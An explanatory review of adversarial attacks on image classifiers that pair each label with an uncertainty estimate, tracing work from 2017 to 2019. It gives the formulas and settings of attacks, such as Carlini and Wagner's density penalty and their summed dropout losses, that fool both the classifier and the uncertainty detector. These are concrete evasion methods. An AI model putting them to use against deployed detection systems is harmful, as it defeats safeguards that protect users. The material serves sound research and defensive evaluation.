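# Two-stage adversarial attacks on classifiers and their uncertainty estimates

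## Classifiers, uncertainty estimates and detectors that reject doubtful inputs

A two-stage adversarial attack alters an input to a machine-learning classifier so that the classifier mislabels it and reports low uncertainty about the label. The attack targets systems that compute an uncertainty estimate with each label and withhold the label when the estimate is too high. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) gives the example of a post office that sorts letters by zip code and hands the doubtful ones to a person.

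*Efficient Visualization of Neural Networks with Generative Models and Adversarial Perturbations* (2024) repeats a common example in which an attacker makes a small, calculated change to the pixels of a panda photograph, and the classifier labels it a gibbon with high confidence. If a system with a rejection rule receives this picture and its uncertainty estimate is above the limit, the system withholds the label and the attack fails. Otherwise, it returns "gibbon" as an ordinary answer.

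### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A neural network that sorts images into K classes first computes K real numbers, called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the label is the class with the highest probability. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example as an input x′ that lies close to a natural input x and receives a different label. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, point out that classifiers get adversarial examples wrong far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger than the adversarial change.

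"Close" needs a measure. Write δ = x′ − x for the change. Its L-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any single pixel value, and its L2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The perturbation budget ε is the largest norm the attacker may use, always counted from the original input:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The choice of norm affects which changes a budget allows. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures of ten kinds of object, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, scaled here to run from 0 to 1. A common L-infinity budget for it is 8/255, or about 0.031. Changing every value by that much moves the image an L2 distance of about 1.74. An L2 budget of 1.74 would allow the same change, but it would also allow an attacker to change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest alone.

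*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why such small changes can have a large effect. Suppose part of a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. If the attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every pixel that has a negative weight by ε, the sum grows by εmn. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 8/255, that is about 96m, although each pixel value has moved by only about 0.031. A linear model with enough inputs is therefore vulnerable, and the paper argues that neural networks behave linearly enough to share the weakness.

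### One gradient step and many

To find such a change in a real network, the attacker needs a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true class y:

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x)

With natural logarithms, which all the figures below use, the loss is 0.11 when the true class has probability 0.9 and 4.6 when it has probability 0.01. The attacker tries to maximise L(x + δ, y) within the budget. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training, gives the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to every pixel.

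The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues spends the whole L-infinity budget in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y))

The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's gradient, so each pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly ε. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

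A single step relies on the gradient at the starting point, and the gradient changes as the image moves. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and recomputes the gradient each time:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ, y)) )

Here Π is the projection, which returns the image to the nearest point inside the budget around the original x. The name includes "descent" because raising the loss is the same as descending on its negative. Kurakin and colleagues had described this loop as the basic iterative method and started it from the original image. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started it from a random point inside the budget.

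For an L-infinity budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. A second clip keeps the values within the valid image range. The following step comes partway through a run that began at a random point, and uses whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2.

| Pixel | Original | Before the step | Gradient | After moving by 2 | Allowed range | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
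| A | 120 | 127 | +0.40 | 129 | 112 to 128 | 128 |
| B | 200 | 195 | −0.02 | 193 | 192 to 208 | 193 |
| C | 3 | 1 | −1.30 | −1 | 0 to 11 | 0 |

Pixel A moves past the budget and is set back to the budget's edge. Pixel B moves as far as the others despite its tiny gradient, and its new value needs no correction. Pixel C is still within 8 of its original value, but it has gone below 0, the darkest value a pixel can have, so it is raised to 0.

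The L2 version replaces the signs with the gradient divided by its L2 norm, so pixels with larger gradients change more. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes this rule for the single-step case. If δ is longer than ε after a step, the attacker shortens it to length ε.

The extra steps lowered accuracy further when Mądry and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples. The network labelled 87.3% of clean test images correctly, but its accuracy fell to 56.1% under FGSM with ε = 8, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final classification losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does.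 The experiments did not measure how uncertain the network was at the points PGD reached.

### Where uncertainty estimates come from

The simplest uncertainty estimate uses the softmax probabilities of one network. Their entropy,

H(p) = −Σ p(y) log p(y), summed over the classes,

is zero when one class has all the probability. It reaches log K when all K classes are equally likely, which is 2.30 for ten classes. Adversarial examples can score very low on it. If the top class has a probability of 97.6%, the average confidence in the maxout experiment, the entropy is at most 0.17.

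Gal and Ghahramani warned against reading softmax output as confidence. A trained network is a single function fitted to the data, and far from the data its output can be extreme even though no data supports it. In their sketch of a two-class problem, the network assigns a point well outside the training range to class 1 with probability 1, even though a wide range of functions is plausible there. Several methods therefore check how far predictions from different sets of weights agree.

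Monte Carlo dropout gets these predictions from one network. Dropout disables randomly chosen units during training, and most users turn it off afterwards. Gal and Ghahramani left it on, ran the same input through the network T times and averaged the results. The method needs no change to a network that already uses dropout, and the T passes can run in parallel.

A deep ensemble is a set of separately trained networks. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) recommended five networks by default and averaged their predicted probabilities. All the networks were trained on the full training set and differed only in their random starting weights and the order of the data, which was enough for good performance.

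A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights ω. Its designer chooses a prior distribution, and Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data D to give the posterior p(ω | D). The network's prediction is the average of p(y | x, ω) over that posterior. No one can compute the posterior exactly for a network of useful size, so BNN methods approximate it in different ways.

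Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples a network's weights by simulating the motion of a particle over a surface that the posterior defines. As the run gets longer, the distribution of the samples approaches the true posterior. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) call HMC the "gold standard" but put its practical limit at a few hundred thousand weights. For their own HMC networks, they discarded the first 100 samples, drawn while the simulation was settling, and kept the next 100.

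Variational inference replaces sampling with optimisation. The implementer picks a family of simple distributions q(ω) and looks for the member closest to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The search amounts to maximising

E_q[ log p(D | ω) ] − KL( q ‖ prior ),

where the first term rewards a good fit to the data and the second penalises departure from the prior. Parameter-space variational inference (PSVI) gives each weight its own independent distribution. Function-space variational inference (FSVI) frames the optimisation in terms of the functions that the weights produce. Monte Carlo dropout belongs here too, with a q that sets random parts of the weight matrices to zero. These methods scale to large networks, but they generally come with no guarantee of reaching the true posterior.

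### Splitting total uncertainty

With T weight samples from any of these methods, the averaged prediction is p̄ = (1/T) Σ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the prediction from sample i. The entropy of p̄ is the total uncertainty, and it splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(pᵢ) + I

The first part is the expected data uncertainty, which is the average entropy of the individual predictions. The second, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures model uncertainty, or how much the predictions from different weight samples disagree. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, describe this mutual information as the information one would gain about the weights by learning the label of x.

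Two weight samples and two classes are enough to show the split.

| Sample 1 | Sample 2 | Average | Total uncertainty | Expected data uncertainty | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0 |

In the first row, each sample is fairly confident but they predict different classes, so mutual information makes up more than half of the total uncertainty. The second row has the same total, but neither sample clearly favors a class, so more agreement between them would not reduce it. If the first class is the true one, the third row shows what an attacker wants: both samples predict the same wrong class, and the total uncertainty is half that of the other rows.

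Mutual information, which measures model uncertainty, can never exceed total uncertainty, the entropy of the prediction, because the expected data uncertainty is never negative. Smith and Gal conclude that any prediction with low entropy also has low mutual information. An attacker who pushes total uncertainty towards zero therefore defeats a detector based on either quantity. Feng's group attacked only total uncertainty because it had found no evidence that model uncertainty worked better for detection.

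The entropy of the averaged prediction remains the standard measure, but it is disputed. Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024), in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*, list several objections, including that it is poorly suited to some uses, such as models that predict a sequence one item at a time, and that it lacks some expected theoretical properties. Their framework contains nine measures, which differ in which model makes the prediction and in how they approximate the unknown true model.

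### Attacking a model that gives random outputs

A network with random weights returns a slightly different prediction on every pass, so an attacker can raise either the average loss of the individual samples or the loss of the averaged prediction p̄, which is −log p̄(y | x). Feng and colleagues recommend the second option, which directly targets the prediction that determines the label.

The average loss over weight samples can differ widely from the loss of the averaged prediction. Suppose three weight samples give the true class probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.000001. The average loss is 4.6, about the same as for a single network that gives the true class a probability of 1%. But the averaged prediction gives the true class 66%, so its loss is 0.42 and the predicted label is correct.

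The gradients of the two losses also differ. The loss of one sample changes with the logit of the true class at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.01 for each of the two correct samples and almost 1 for the third. An attacker who follows the average loss therefore works almost entirely on the sample that is already wrong. In the loss of the averaged prediction, each sample's rate is proportional to p(1 − p), which is about 0.01 for the correct samples and 0.000001 for the wrong one, so the attacker works on the samples that still need to change. Feng's group drew 10 weight samples for each step of their attacks and 100 to measure the resulting accuracy.

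### Rejecting inputs above a threshold

Selective prediction uses an uncertainty estimate to decide whether to label an input. Given an estimate u(x) and a threshold τ, the system outputs its label if u(x) ≤ τ and abstains otherwise. The same rule serves as a detector of adversarial examples if abstentions are treated as alarms. Lowering the threshold stops more attacks but also rejects more legitimate inputs.

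The true positive rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate inputs that it flags. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the trade-off between them by plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate as τ varies. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen adversarial input has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen legitimate one, with ties counting half. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

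If four clean inputs have uncertainties of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.60, and four adversarial inputs have 0.15, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.90, a threshold of 0.3 catches three adversarial inputs and flags one clean input. The true positive rate is 75% and the false positive rate is 25%. The adversarial input is more uncertain in 13 of the 16 possible pairs of one clean and one adversarial input, so the AUC is 13/16, or 0.81. If the attacker then lowers the adversarial uncertainties to 0.02, 0.04, 0.08 and 0.12, the threshold catches none of them and the AUC drops to 3/16, or 0.19. Lowering the threshold would flag a second clean input before it caught any adversarial ones, because the clean inputs now tend to have higher uncertainty.

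A detector's AUC also depends on which inputs count as legitimate. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) includes images with random noise among them, which makes the test harder than using clean images alone. Neither rate reflects whether the classifier labels accepted inputs correctly, so Feng's group scored detectors by average selective accuracy, the accuracy on accepted inputs averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%.

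### What the attacker knows

Carlini and Wagner test each detector against three kinds of attacker. The zero-knowledge attacker targets the classifier without knowing that a detector exists. The perfect-knowledge attacker knows the detection scheme and all its parameters, and can target the classifier and the detector together. The limited-knowledge attacker knows the scheme and its training method but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute on similar data and attacks that, relying on transferability, the tendency of examples that fool one model to fool another.

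A detector that misses the zero-knowledge attacker's examples has failed and needs no further testing. One that withstands the perfect-knowledge attacker should withstand the others, provided that the test used a good attack. Carlini and Wagner found that when the attack used the most obvious loss function, many defences appeared much more robust than they were.

Feng's group assumed perfect knowledge, or white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the full model and can draw weight samples from its posterior. An adaptive attack is one designed against a particular defence. Two-stage attacks are adaptive because their second stage lowers the uncertainty estimate that the detector compares with its threshold.

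### Why adversarial examples were expected to look uncertain

Very few of all possible arrangements of pixels look like natural images, and many researchers believe that those few lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold. Feinman and colleagues reasoned that moving along this surface can change what an image really shows, whereas an adversarial change leaves the true content as it was, so it must push the image off the surface. The training data barely constrain the model's predictions there. Weight samples that give similar predictions near the data can therefore give different ones off the surface, which should raise the uncertainty estimate and allow it to serve as a detector.

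Smith and Gal gave another reason to prefer mutual information to total uncertainty. A digit that could be a 1 or a 7 has high total uncertainty even if nobody has tampered with it, so a detector based on the total would raise a false alarm. The weight samples should agree that the digit is ambiguous, which keeps its mutual information low. Researchers showed some early optimism about the approach, and *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (2017) cited evidence that models with good uncertainty estimates might prevent some types of adversarial example.

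Even if the manifold picture is right, the argument predicts high uncertainty off the manifold only for an ideal Bayesian model, and real detectors use approximations. Smith and Gal mapped the uncertainty of a dropout network over a compressed representation of MNIST digits and found regions away from the training data where the estimated uncertainty was still low. They also observed that ordinary attacks reduce entropy as a side effect. Pushing the probability of a wrong class towards 1 leaves little for the other classes, so the prediction becomes more certain even when the attack ignores the detector.

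## 2017 to 2019, uncertainty as a detector and the first attacks on it

Between 2017 and 2019, several groups tested whether uncertainty estimates rise on adversarial examples, and others designed attacks meant to keep uncertainty low. The early tests mostly used attacks that aimed only to change the predicted label. Uncertainty often rose under those attacks, but some of the same experiments showed signs that it might not detect attacks reliably.

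### Dropout variance and kernel density

Feinman and colleagues combined two measurements in one detector. For uncertainty, they ran each image through a dropout network T = 50 times and computed the variance of the predictions:

U(x) = (1/T) Σ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖p̄‖²

Here ‖pᵢ‖² is the sum of the squared class probabilities from pass i, and p̄ is the average prediction. U is zero when every pass gives the same probabilities. Two passes that give (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) have U = 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32.

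The other measurement, kernel density, reflects how closely an image resembles the training images of its predicted class. The group compared images by their activations φ(x) in the network's last hidden layer, where they expected each class to form a simpler shape than it does among raw pixels:

K(x) = Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ² ), summed over training images xᵢ of the predicted class

The bandwidth σ sets how quickly a training image's contribution to the density fades with distance. An image far from all the training images in its predicted class has a density near zero. An adversarial image might instead land close to the wrong class, where its density looks normal, and the group hoped dropout variance would catch such images.

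Feinman's group attacked only images that the network had labelled correctly. Besides FGSM, they used two versions of the basic iterative method (BIM). BIM-A stops as soon as the label changes, while BIM-B runs for a fixed number of steps, well past that point. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) pushes a few influential pixels to their extreme values. The Carlini and Wagner (C&W) attack solves an optimisation problem, and the group used a version that changes few pixels. The results on CIFAR-10 were as follows.

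| Attack | Mean L2 change | More uncertain than the original | Lower density than the original | AUC of the combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 2.74 | 74.7% | 70.1% | 0.72 |
| BIM-A | 0.48 | 83.4% | 76.4% | 0.81 |
| BIM-B | 2.14 | 4.0% | 98.8% | 0.95 |
| JSMA | 3.45 | 93.5% | 91.5% | 0.92 |
| C&W | 2.70 | 92.9% | 92.4% | 0.92 |

The combined detector was a logistic regression on the two measurements, and the group trained it on examples from the same kinds of attack they later tested it on. Across all the attacks, it had an AUC of 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.

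The low uncertainty under BIM-B was an early sign that attacks could evade detectors based on uncertainty. Both versions of BIM follow the same gradient, but BIM-A stops at the decision boundary, where two classes have similar probabilities and dropout can easily switch the prediction between them. BIM-B continues until the wrong class dominates. Its extra steps lowered the uncertainty of nearly every CIFAR-10 image, although its loss had no term for uncertainty. The detector still worked because it also used density, which had fallen for those images. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where 60.7% of the BIM-B images were more uncertain than their originals. Feinman's group concluded that attacks generally raise uncertainty.

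### Four Bayesian networks on MNIST

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, compared dropout with three other ways to approximate a Bayesian neural network. Two used variational inference, and the third updated its weight distribution one training example at a time. They attacked the networks with FGSM on the loss of the prediction averaged over 100 weight samples.

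The group tracked total uncertainty, mutual information and the variation ratio, which is the share of weight samples that give a label other than the most common one. If 80 of 100 samples give the label "7", the variation ratio is 0.2. All three measures rose as the attack grew stronger. They also rose when the adversarial images came from a separate, ordinary network.

Random noise raised the uncertainty measures much as adversarial perturbations did, but accuracy fell sharply only when the noise's standard deviation reached about 0.5 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Rawat and colleagues took this similarity as a sign that the networks treat adversarial images as points far from the training data, and concluded that BNNs "can be considered for detecting adversarial examples". *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017) reported a similar result with the entropy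 of ten dropout passes, and added that adversarial inputs needed much more research.

The evidence for a working detector was weak. Rawat's group set no threshold, reported no detection rates, and used only a one-step attack on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner advise against relying on one-step attacks or on MNIST, because most detectors that catch FGSM, a one-step attack, fail against stronger attacks, and results on MNIST often do not carry over to CIFAR-10. Rawat's group also found that one of the four networks was highly confident about some images of pure noise.

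### Mutual information on photographs of cats and dogs

Smith and Gal argued that earlier studies had given too little thought to the choice of uncertainty measure. They began by explaining why Feinman's dropout variance had worked. If log p is replaced by the first term of its series, p − 1, the entropy of a prediction becomes

H(p) = −Σ p log p ≈ Σ p(1 − p) = 1 − ‖p‖².

With this approximation in both of its entropy terms, mutual information becomes

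I ≈ (1 − ‖p̄‖²) − (1/T) Σ (1 − ‖pᵢ‖²) = (1/T) Σ ‖pᵢ‖² − ‖p̄‖²,

which is exactly U. For the two passes that gave (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), U is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.37. Dropout variance is therefore a rough measure of model uncertainty.

Next they compared mutual information with total uncertainty on images halfway between two MNIST digits of different classes, using 3,000 pairs. Averaging the pixels gives an image that looks like a double exposure and does not resemble any handwritten digit. Averaging the two digits' codes in an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Total uncertainty was high for both kinds of image. Mutual information was high for the double exposures but stayed low for the ambiguous digits, which a detector should accept.

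The main test used photographs of cats and dogs. Smith and Gal took an existing network trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and replaced its last layer. They applied dropout only to that layer and ran each image through the network 20 times. The legitimate inputs were test photographs with and without random noise. The three attacks were BIM, MIM (the momentum iterative method, which adds a running average of past gradients to BIM) and a single-step gradient attack. Each used L-infinity budgets of 5 and 10.

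Mutual information had an AUC between 0.66 and 0.73 against BIM and MIM. Its AUC against the single-step attack was only 0.53 to 0.56, and about 0.49 to 0.50 when Smith and Gal counted only the images whose label had changed. The entropy of the dropout network had an AUC between 0.05 and 0.07 against BIM and MIM. They concluded that only mutual information was useful for detection, a claim that Feng and colleagues re-examined in 2024.

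An AUC of 0.05 means that the adversarial image nearly always had lower entropy than the legitimate one. A rule that rejected images with unusually low entropy would have scored 0.95, but an attacker could try to evade it by stopping closer to the decision boundary, as BIM-A does. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so the disagreement that exposed the attacks must also have been small, and none of the attacks had been designed to remove it.

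Smith and Gal attributed dropout's weakness as a defence to its crude approximation of the posterior. They found that even a small ensemble of dropout networks removed some of the regions of false confidence they had mapped on MNIST. They also wrote that dropout makes a network harder to attack, but their table does not support this. BIM with a budget of 5 changed the label of 90.0% of images on the dropout network and 75.7% on the same network without dropout.

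### An attack in two phases

Carlini and Wagner had already attacked both of Feinman's measurements in 2017, as part of a study of ten detectors. Their basic attack looks for the nearest image that the network assigns to a chosen wrong class t. With Z for the logits, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ ).

The loss ℓ is positive while another class scores higher than t, and it falls until t leads by κ. After that, ℓ is constant and only the distance term has an effect. A binary search finds the constant c, since the distance term dominates and the label does not change if c is too small, while the image ends up further from the original than necessary if c is too large. On an undefended MNIST network, the attack needed a mean L2 change of 2.05.

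On CIFAR-10, this attack defeated the kernel density detector without any adjustment. For 80% of test images, the adversarial version had a higher density than the original. Feinman's group had found a lower density in 92.4% of cases, using a different network and version of the attack.

On MNIST the detector did catch the basic attack, so Carlini and Wagner added a penalty for low density:

ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log K(x′) − m, 0 )

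They set m to the median of −log K over the training images. The penalty is therefore zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of the training images. The attack then ran in two phases:

1. Run the basic attack. The resulting image x̂ has the wrong label, but the detector usually flags it.
2. Start from x̂ and use gradient descent to minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′)).

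The attack had two phases so that each could use its own value of c, since causing the error and hiding it may need different values.

The second phase keeps the classification loss, so it is a weighted-sum attack that starts from an image the network already misclassifies. The form of ℓ limits the conflict between the two terms. While the target class leads by at least κ, the gradient of ℓ is zero, so ℓ does not oppose the density penalty. If the lead falls below κ, the gradient of ℓ acts to increase it again.

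The attack produced MNIST images that the detector accepted, at a mean L2 change of 3.81. Spread evenly over the 784 pixels, this is about 0.14 per pixel, compared with 0.07 for the undefended network. People could begin to notice a change of this size. The attacker did not need the defender's training data. When the defender used 95% of the training set and the attacker estimated density from the other 5%, the attack worked equally well at the same distortion.

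### Why the obvious attack on dropout failed

Dropout variance was harder to evade. With 30 forward passes and a threshold of 0.02, it detected 96% of FGSM and JSMA examples on MNIST and flagged fewer than 1% of legitimate images. It also detected 75% of the examples from Carlini and Wagner's basic attack on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

They first tried to merge the classifier and the detector into one function. To the ten logits they added an eleventh, which stands for "adversarial":

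Z₁₁(x) = (1 + U(x) − τ) · maxᵢ Zᵢ(x)

When U is above the threshold τ, the factor in brackets is greater than 1 and the eleventh class gets the highest score. An image that the merged function assigns to the target class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. The same construction had beaten a detector built from a second neural network every time. It failed against the detector based on dropout variance, which still caught 60% of the adversarial examples.

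Carlini and Wagner traced the failure to the scale of U, which depends on probabilities instead of logits. The slope of a class's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). This slope is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.0001 at p = 0.9999, 2,500 times smaller. The best value of c is roughly the inverse of the gradient's size, so a value that suits an uncertain prediction is thousands of times too small for a confident one. No single c worked throughout the search, and gradient descent rarely found a successful example.

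They then dropped the uncertainty term altogether. They sampled K versions of the network, each with a fixed pattern of disabled units, and added up their classification losses:

ℓ′(x′) = Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

If every sampled version assigns the image to the target class, a new random version probably will too. A margin makes the predictions agree more closely, which keeps U small. When the target's logit exceeds every other logit by at least κ = 5 in each version, the target's probability in a ten-class network is always at least 1/(1 + 9e⁻⁵), or about 0.94.

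This attack fooled the dropout detector 98% of the time. The mean L2 change was 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.1, about five times the figure for an undefended network, but still too small to see. The MNIST examples also transferred to a separately trained network 90% of the time, and 98% of the time when the mean change rose to 4.23. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten defences that they had not completely broken, and called randomisation the most promising direction for further work.

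Both attacks searched for the smallest change that would work, with no fixed perturbation budget. The 98% success rate therefore does not show how many images the attack could have succeeded on with a change of at most 2.05, the average needed without a detector. Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density introduced the order that later two-stage attacks follow, causing the error first and then concealing it, but it did not require both steps to fit within one limit. Their successful attack on dropout uncertainty had a single phase.

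### Low variance in a Gaussian process

The weakness might have come from dropout's poor approximation rather than from uncertainty itself. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues therefore attacked a Gaussian process in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings* (2018). A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, and it classifies an input by its similarity to the training examples. In their plots, its uncertainty rose smoothly with distance from the training data, whereas dropout networks have regions of false confidence.

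A kernel function k gives the similarity between two inputs, and it approaches zero as they move apart. With X for the training inputs, the variance of the prediction at x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x, X) k(X, X)⁻¹ k(X, x).

If there is only one training example, with k(x, x) = 1 and a similarity of s to the new input, the variance reduces to 1 − s², which is 0.19 for s = 0.9 and 0.75 for s = 0.5. The formula does not contain the labels. The variance measures how unusual an input is, and an attacker can keep it low by staying close to training data of any class.

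Grosse and colleagues first ran existing attacks on spam filtering, malware detection and two tasks with pairs of MNIST digits, 9 against 1 and 3 against 8. Either the confidence or the uncertainty of the adversarial examples differed from that of correctly classified ordinary inputs, so a detector had something to work with. They then designed high-confidence-low-uncertainty (HCLU) examples to remove the difference:

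minimise ‖δ‖ subject to confidence in the wrong class > 0.95 and v(x + δ) ≤ v(x)

The two requirements are constraints, so the attacker does not have to weight one against the other. As in Carlini and Wagner's work, the attack minimised the size of the change but set no upper limit on it. The attack succeeded every time, and the altered digits still looked like their original class.

The group then gave the HCLU examples to a Bayesian neural network, which also confidently misclassified them. The attacker knew that the defence relied on uncertainty but not which model computed it, and used the Gaussian process as a substitute. The result weakens the idea that a better uncertainty estimate would be enough to stop such attacks, although every task had only two classes and the images were small.

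### Changing the label and leaving uncertainty as it was

An attacker can also get past a threshold by keeping uncertainty at the level of the original image. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, took the predicted probabilities for a clean image and swapped those of the top class and the target class. With the result, Pₜ, as the goal, the attack minimises

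KL( Pₜ ‖ P(y | x′) ).

If the network predicts (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the target is the second class, the attack aims for (0.07, 0.90, 0.03). Both have an entropy of 0.39, because entropy does not depend on the order of the classes. A perfect match changes the label without changing the entropy, so the attack needs no separate uncertainty term. Malinin and Gales always chose the second most likely class as the target.

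They tested a plain network, a dropout network and Prior Networks, all on CIFAR-10. A Prior Network returns a positive number α for each class. These numbers are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. The predicted probability of a class is its α divided by the sum of all the αs. The values (90, 7, 3) and (9, 0.7, 0.3) therefore give the same probabilities, but the first set has a larger sum, which means the network is more certain of them.

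Malinin and Gales trained one Prior Network to be certain on CIFAR-10 images and uncertain on images from CIFAR-100, which has different classes. They trained a second one to be uncertain on FGSM examples as well. To attack either network, they swapped the α values of two classes and minimised the KL divergence to the resulting Dirichlet distribution. This attack has to match both the sum and the ratios of the α values.

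They introduced a joint success rate, which counts an attack only if it changes the prediction and keeps the uncertainty below the detector's threshold. They set the threshold where this rate equalled the share of legitimate images that the detector rejected. The detector for the plain network used entropy, and the others used mutual information.

Attacks that ignored the detector often evaded it anyway. BIM and MIM had joint success rates above 90% against both the plain network and the dropout network, even with small budgets, because the networks were less uncertain about the adversarial images than about the real ones. Dropout did no better than the plain network, although both detected FGSM. Attacks on the basic Prior Network needed larger budgets, and their joint success rate reached 80% at a budget of 30. Against the Prior Network trained on FGSM examples, the rate peaked at 15%.

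The attack with swapped probabilities used MIM with 10 to 100 steps and a budget of 40. That budget is presumably on the 0-to-255 pixel scale, which would make it five times the common budget of 8. Against the plain network, the attack reached the target class in almost 100% of cases and reproduced the distribution of entropy exactly. Dropout resisted somewhat better, but the attack still preserved its mutual information almost perfectly. The Prior Networks were much harder to evade. The attack needed many more steps and reached the target class only 45% of the time on the basic version and 40% on the version trained with FGSM. The detection AUC of the Prior Networks fell by about 0.10.

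Malinin and Gales wrote that with appropriate uncertainty measures, adversarial attacks "are not a great security concern", but they also called for tests with stronger attacks. Their experiment is too narrow to support the claim about security. The attack had to produce one particular wrong class and match the whole Dirichlet distribution, whereas a real attacker needs only some wrong label and an uncertainty below the threshold. Carlini and Wagner's first attack on dropout had also failed, but they succeeded after changing the loss.

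The attack did not transfer between separately trained networks, and even the plain network's detector caught the transferred images. Grosse's group had found that its examples transferred, as had Carlini and Wagner. The difference may be because these earlier attacks could make larger changes where needed, and Carlini and Wagner's also had to work for many sampled networks at once.

### Adding output variance to the classification loss

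Sheikholeslami, Jain and Giannakis (2019), in *Minimum Uncertainty Based Detection of Adversaries in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to improve the detector. Ordinary dropout disables every unit in a layer with the same probability. Their method chooses the probabilities separately for each image to minimise the variance caused by sampling, so it keeps strongly active units more often. They expected this to lower uncertainty more for clean images than for adversarial ones, making the two easier to separate. Against a mixture of attacks that ignored the detector, the AUC rose from 0.72 with ordinary dropout to 0.76 on CIFAR-10, and from 0.66 to 0.70 on photographs of cats and dogs.

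For an adaptive test, they used a weighted-sum attack that minimises

log p(y | x + δ) + (μ/R) Σ ‖pᵣ(x + δ) − p̄(x + δ)‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε in the L-infinity norm.

The first term is the log-probability of the true class in the network without random sampling. The second is the variance of the predictions over R = 50 random versions of the network, the same quantity as Feinman's U. The constant μ sets their relative weight. The attack takes a single FGSM step, δ = −ε · sign(g), where g is the gradient of the whole expression. The published formula omits the minus sign, and without it the step would move the image in the wrong direction.

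Sheikholeslami and colleagues ran the attack on the cats-and-dogs photographs with budgets of 10 and 20 and with μ set to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a budget of 10, the variance term lowered the attack's success rate against every detector they compared and did little to hide the remaining errors. The AUC fell slightly for two versions of their own detector and rose slightly for ordinary dropout, where the attack became easier to detect.

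Part of the reason may be that FGSM was a weak attack to build on. In the earlier tests on these photographs, with a budget of 10 and no variance term, FGSM had left accuracy at 74.9%, while MIM had cut it to 12.9%.

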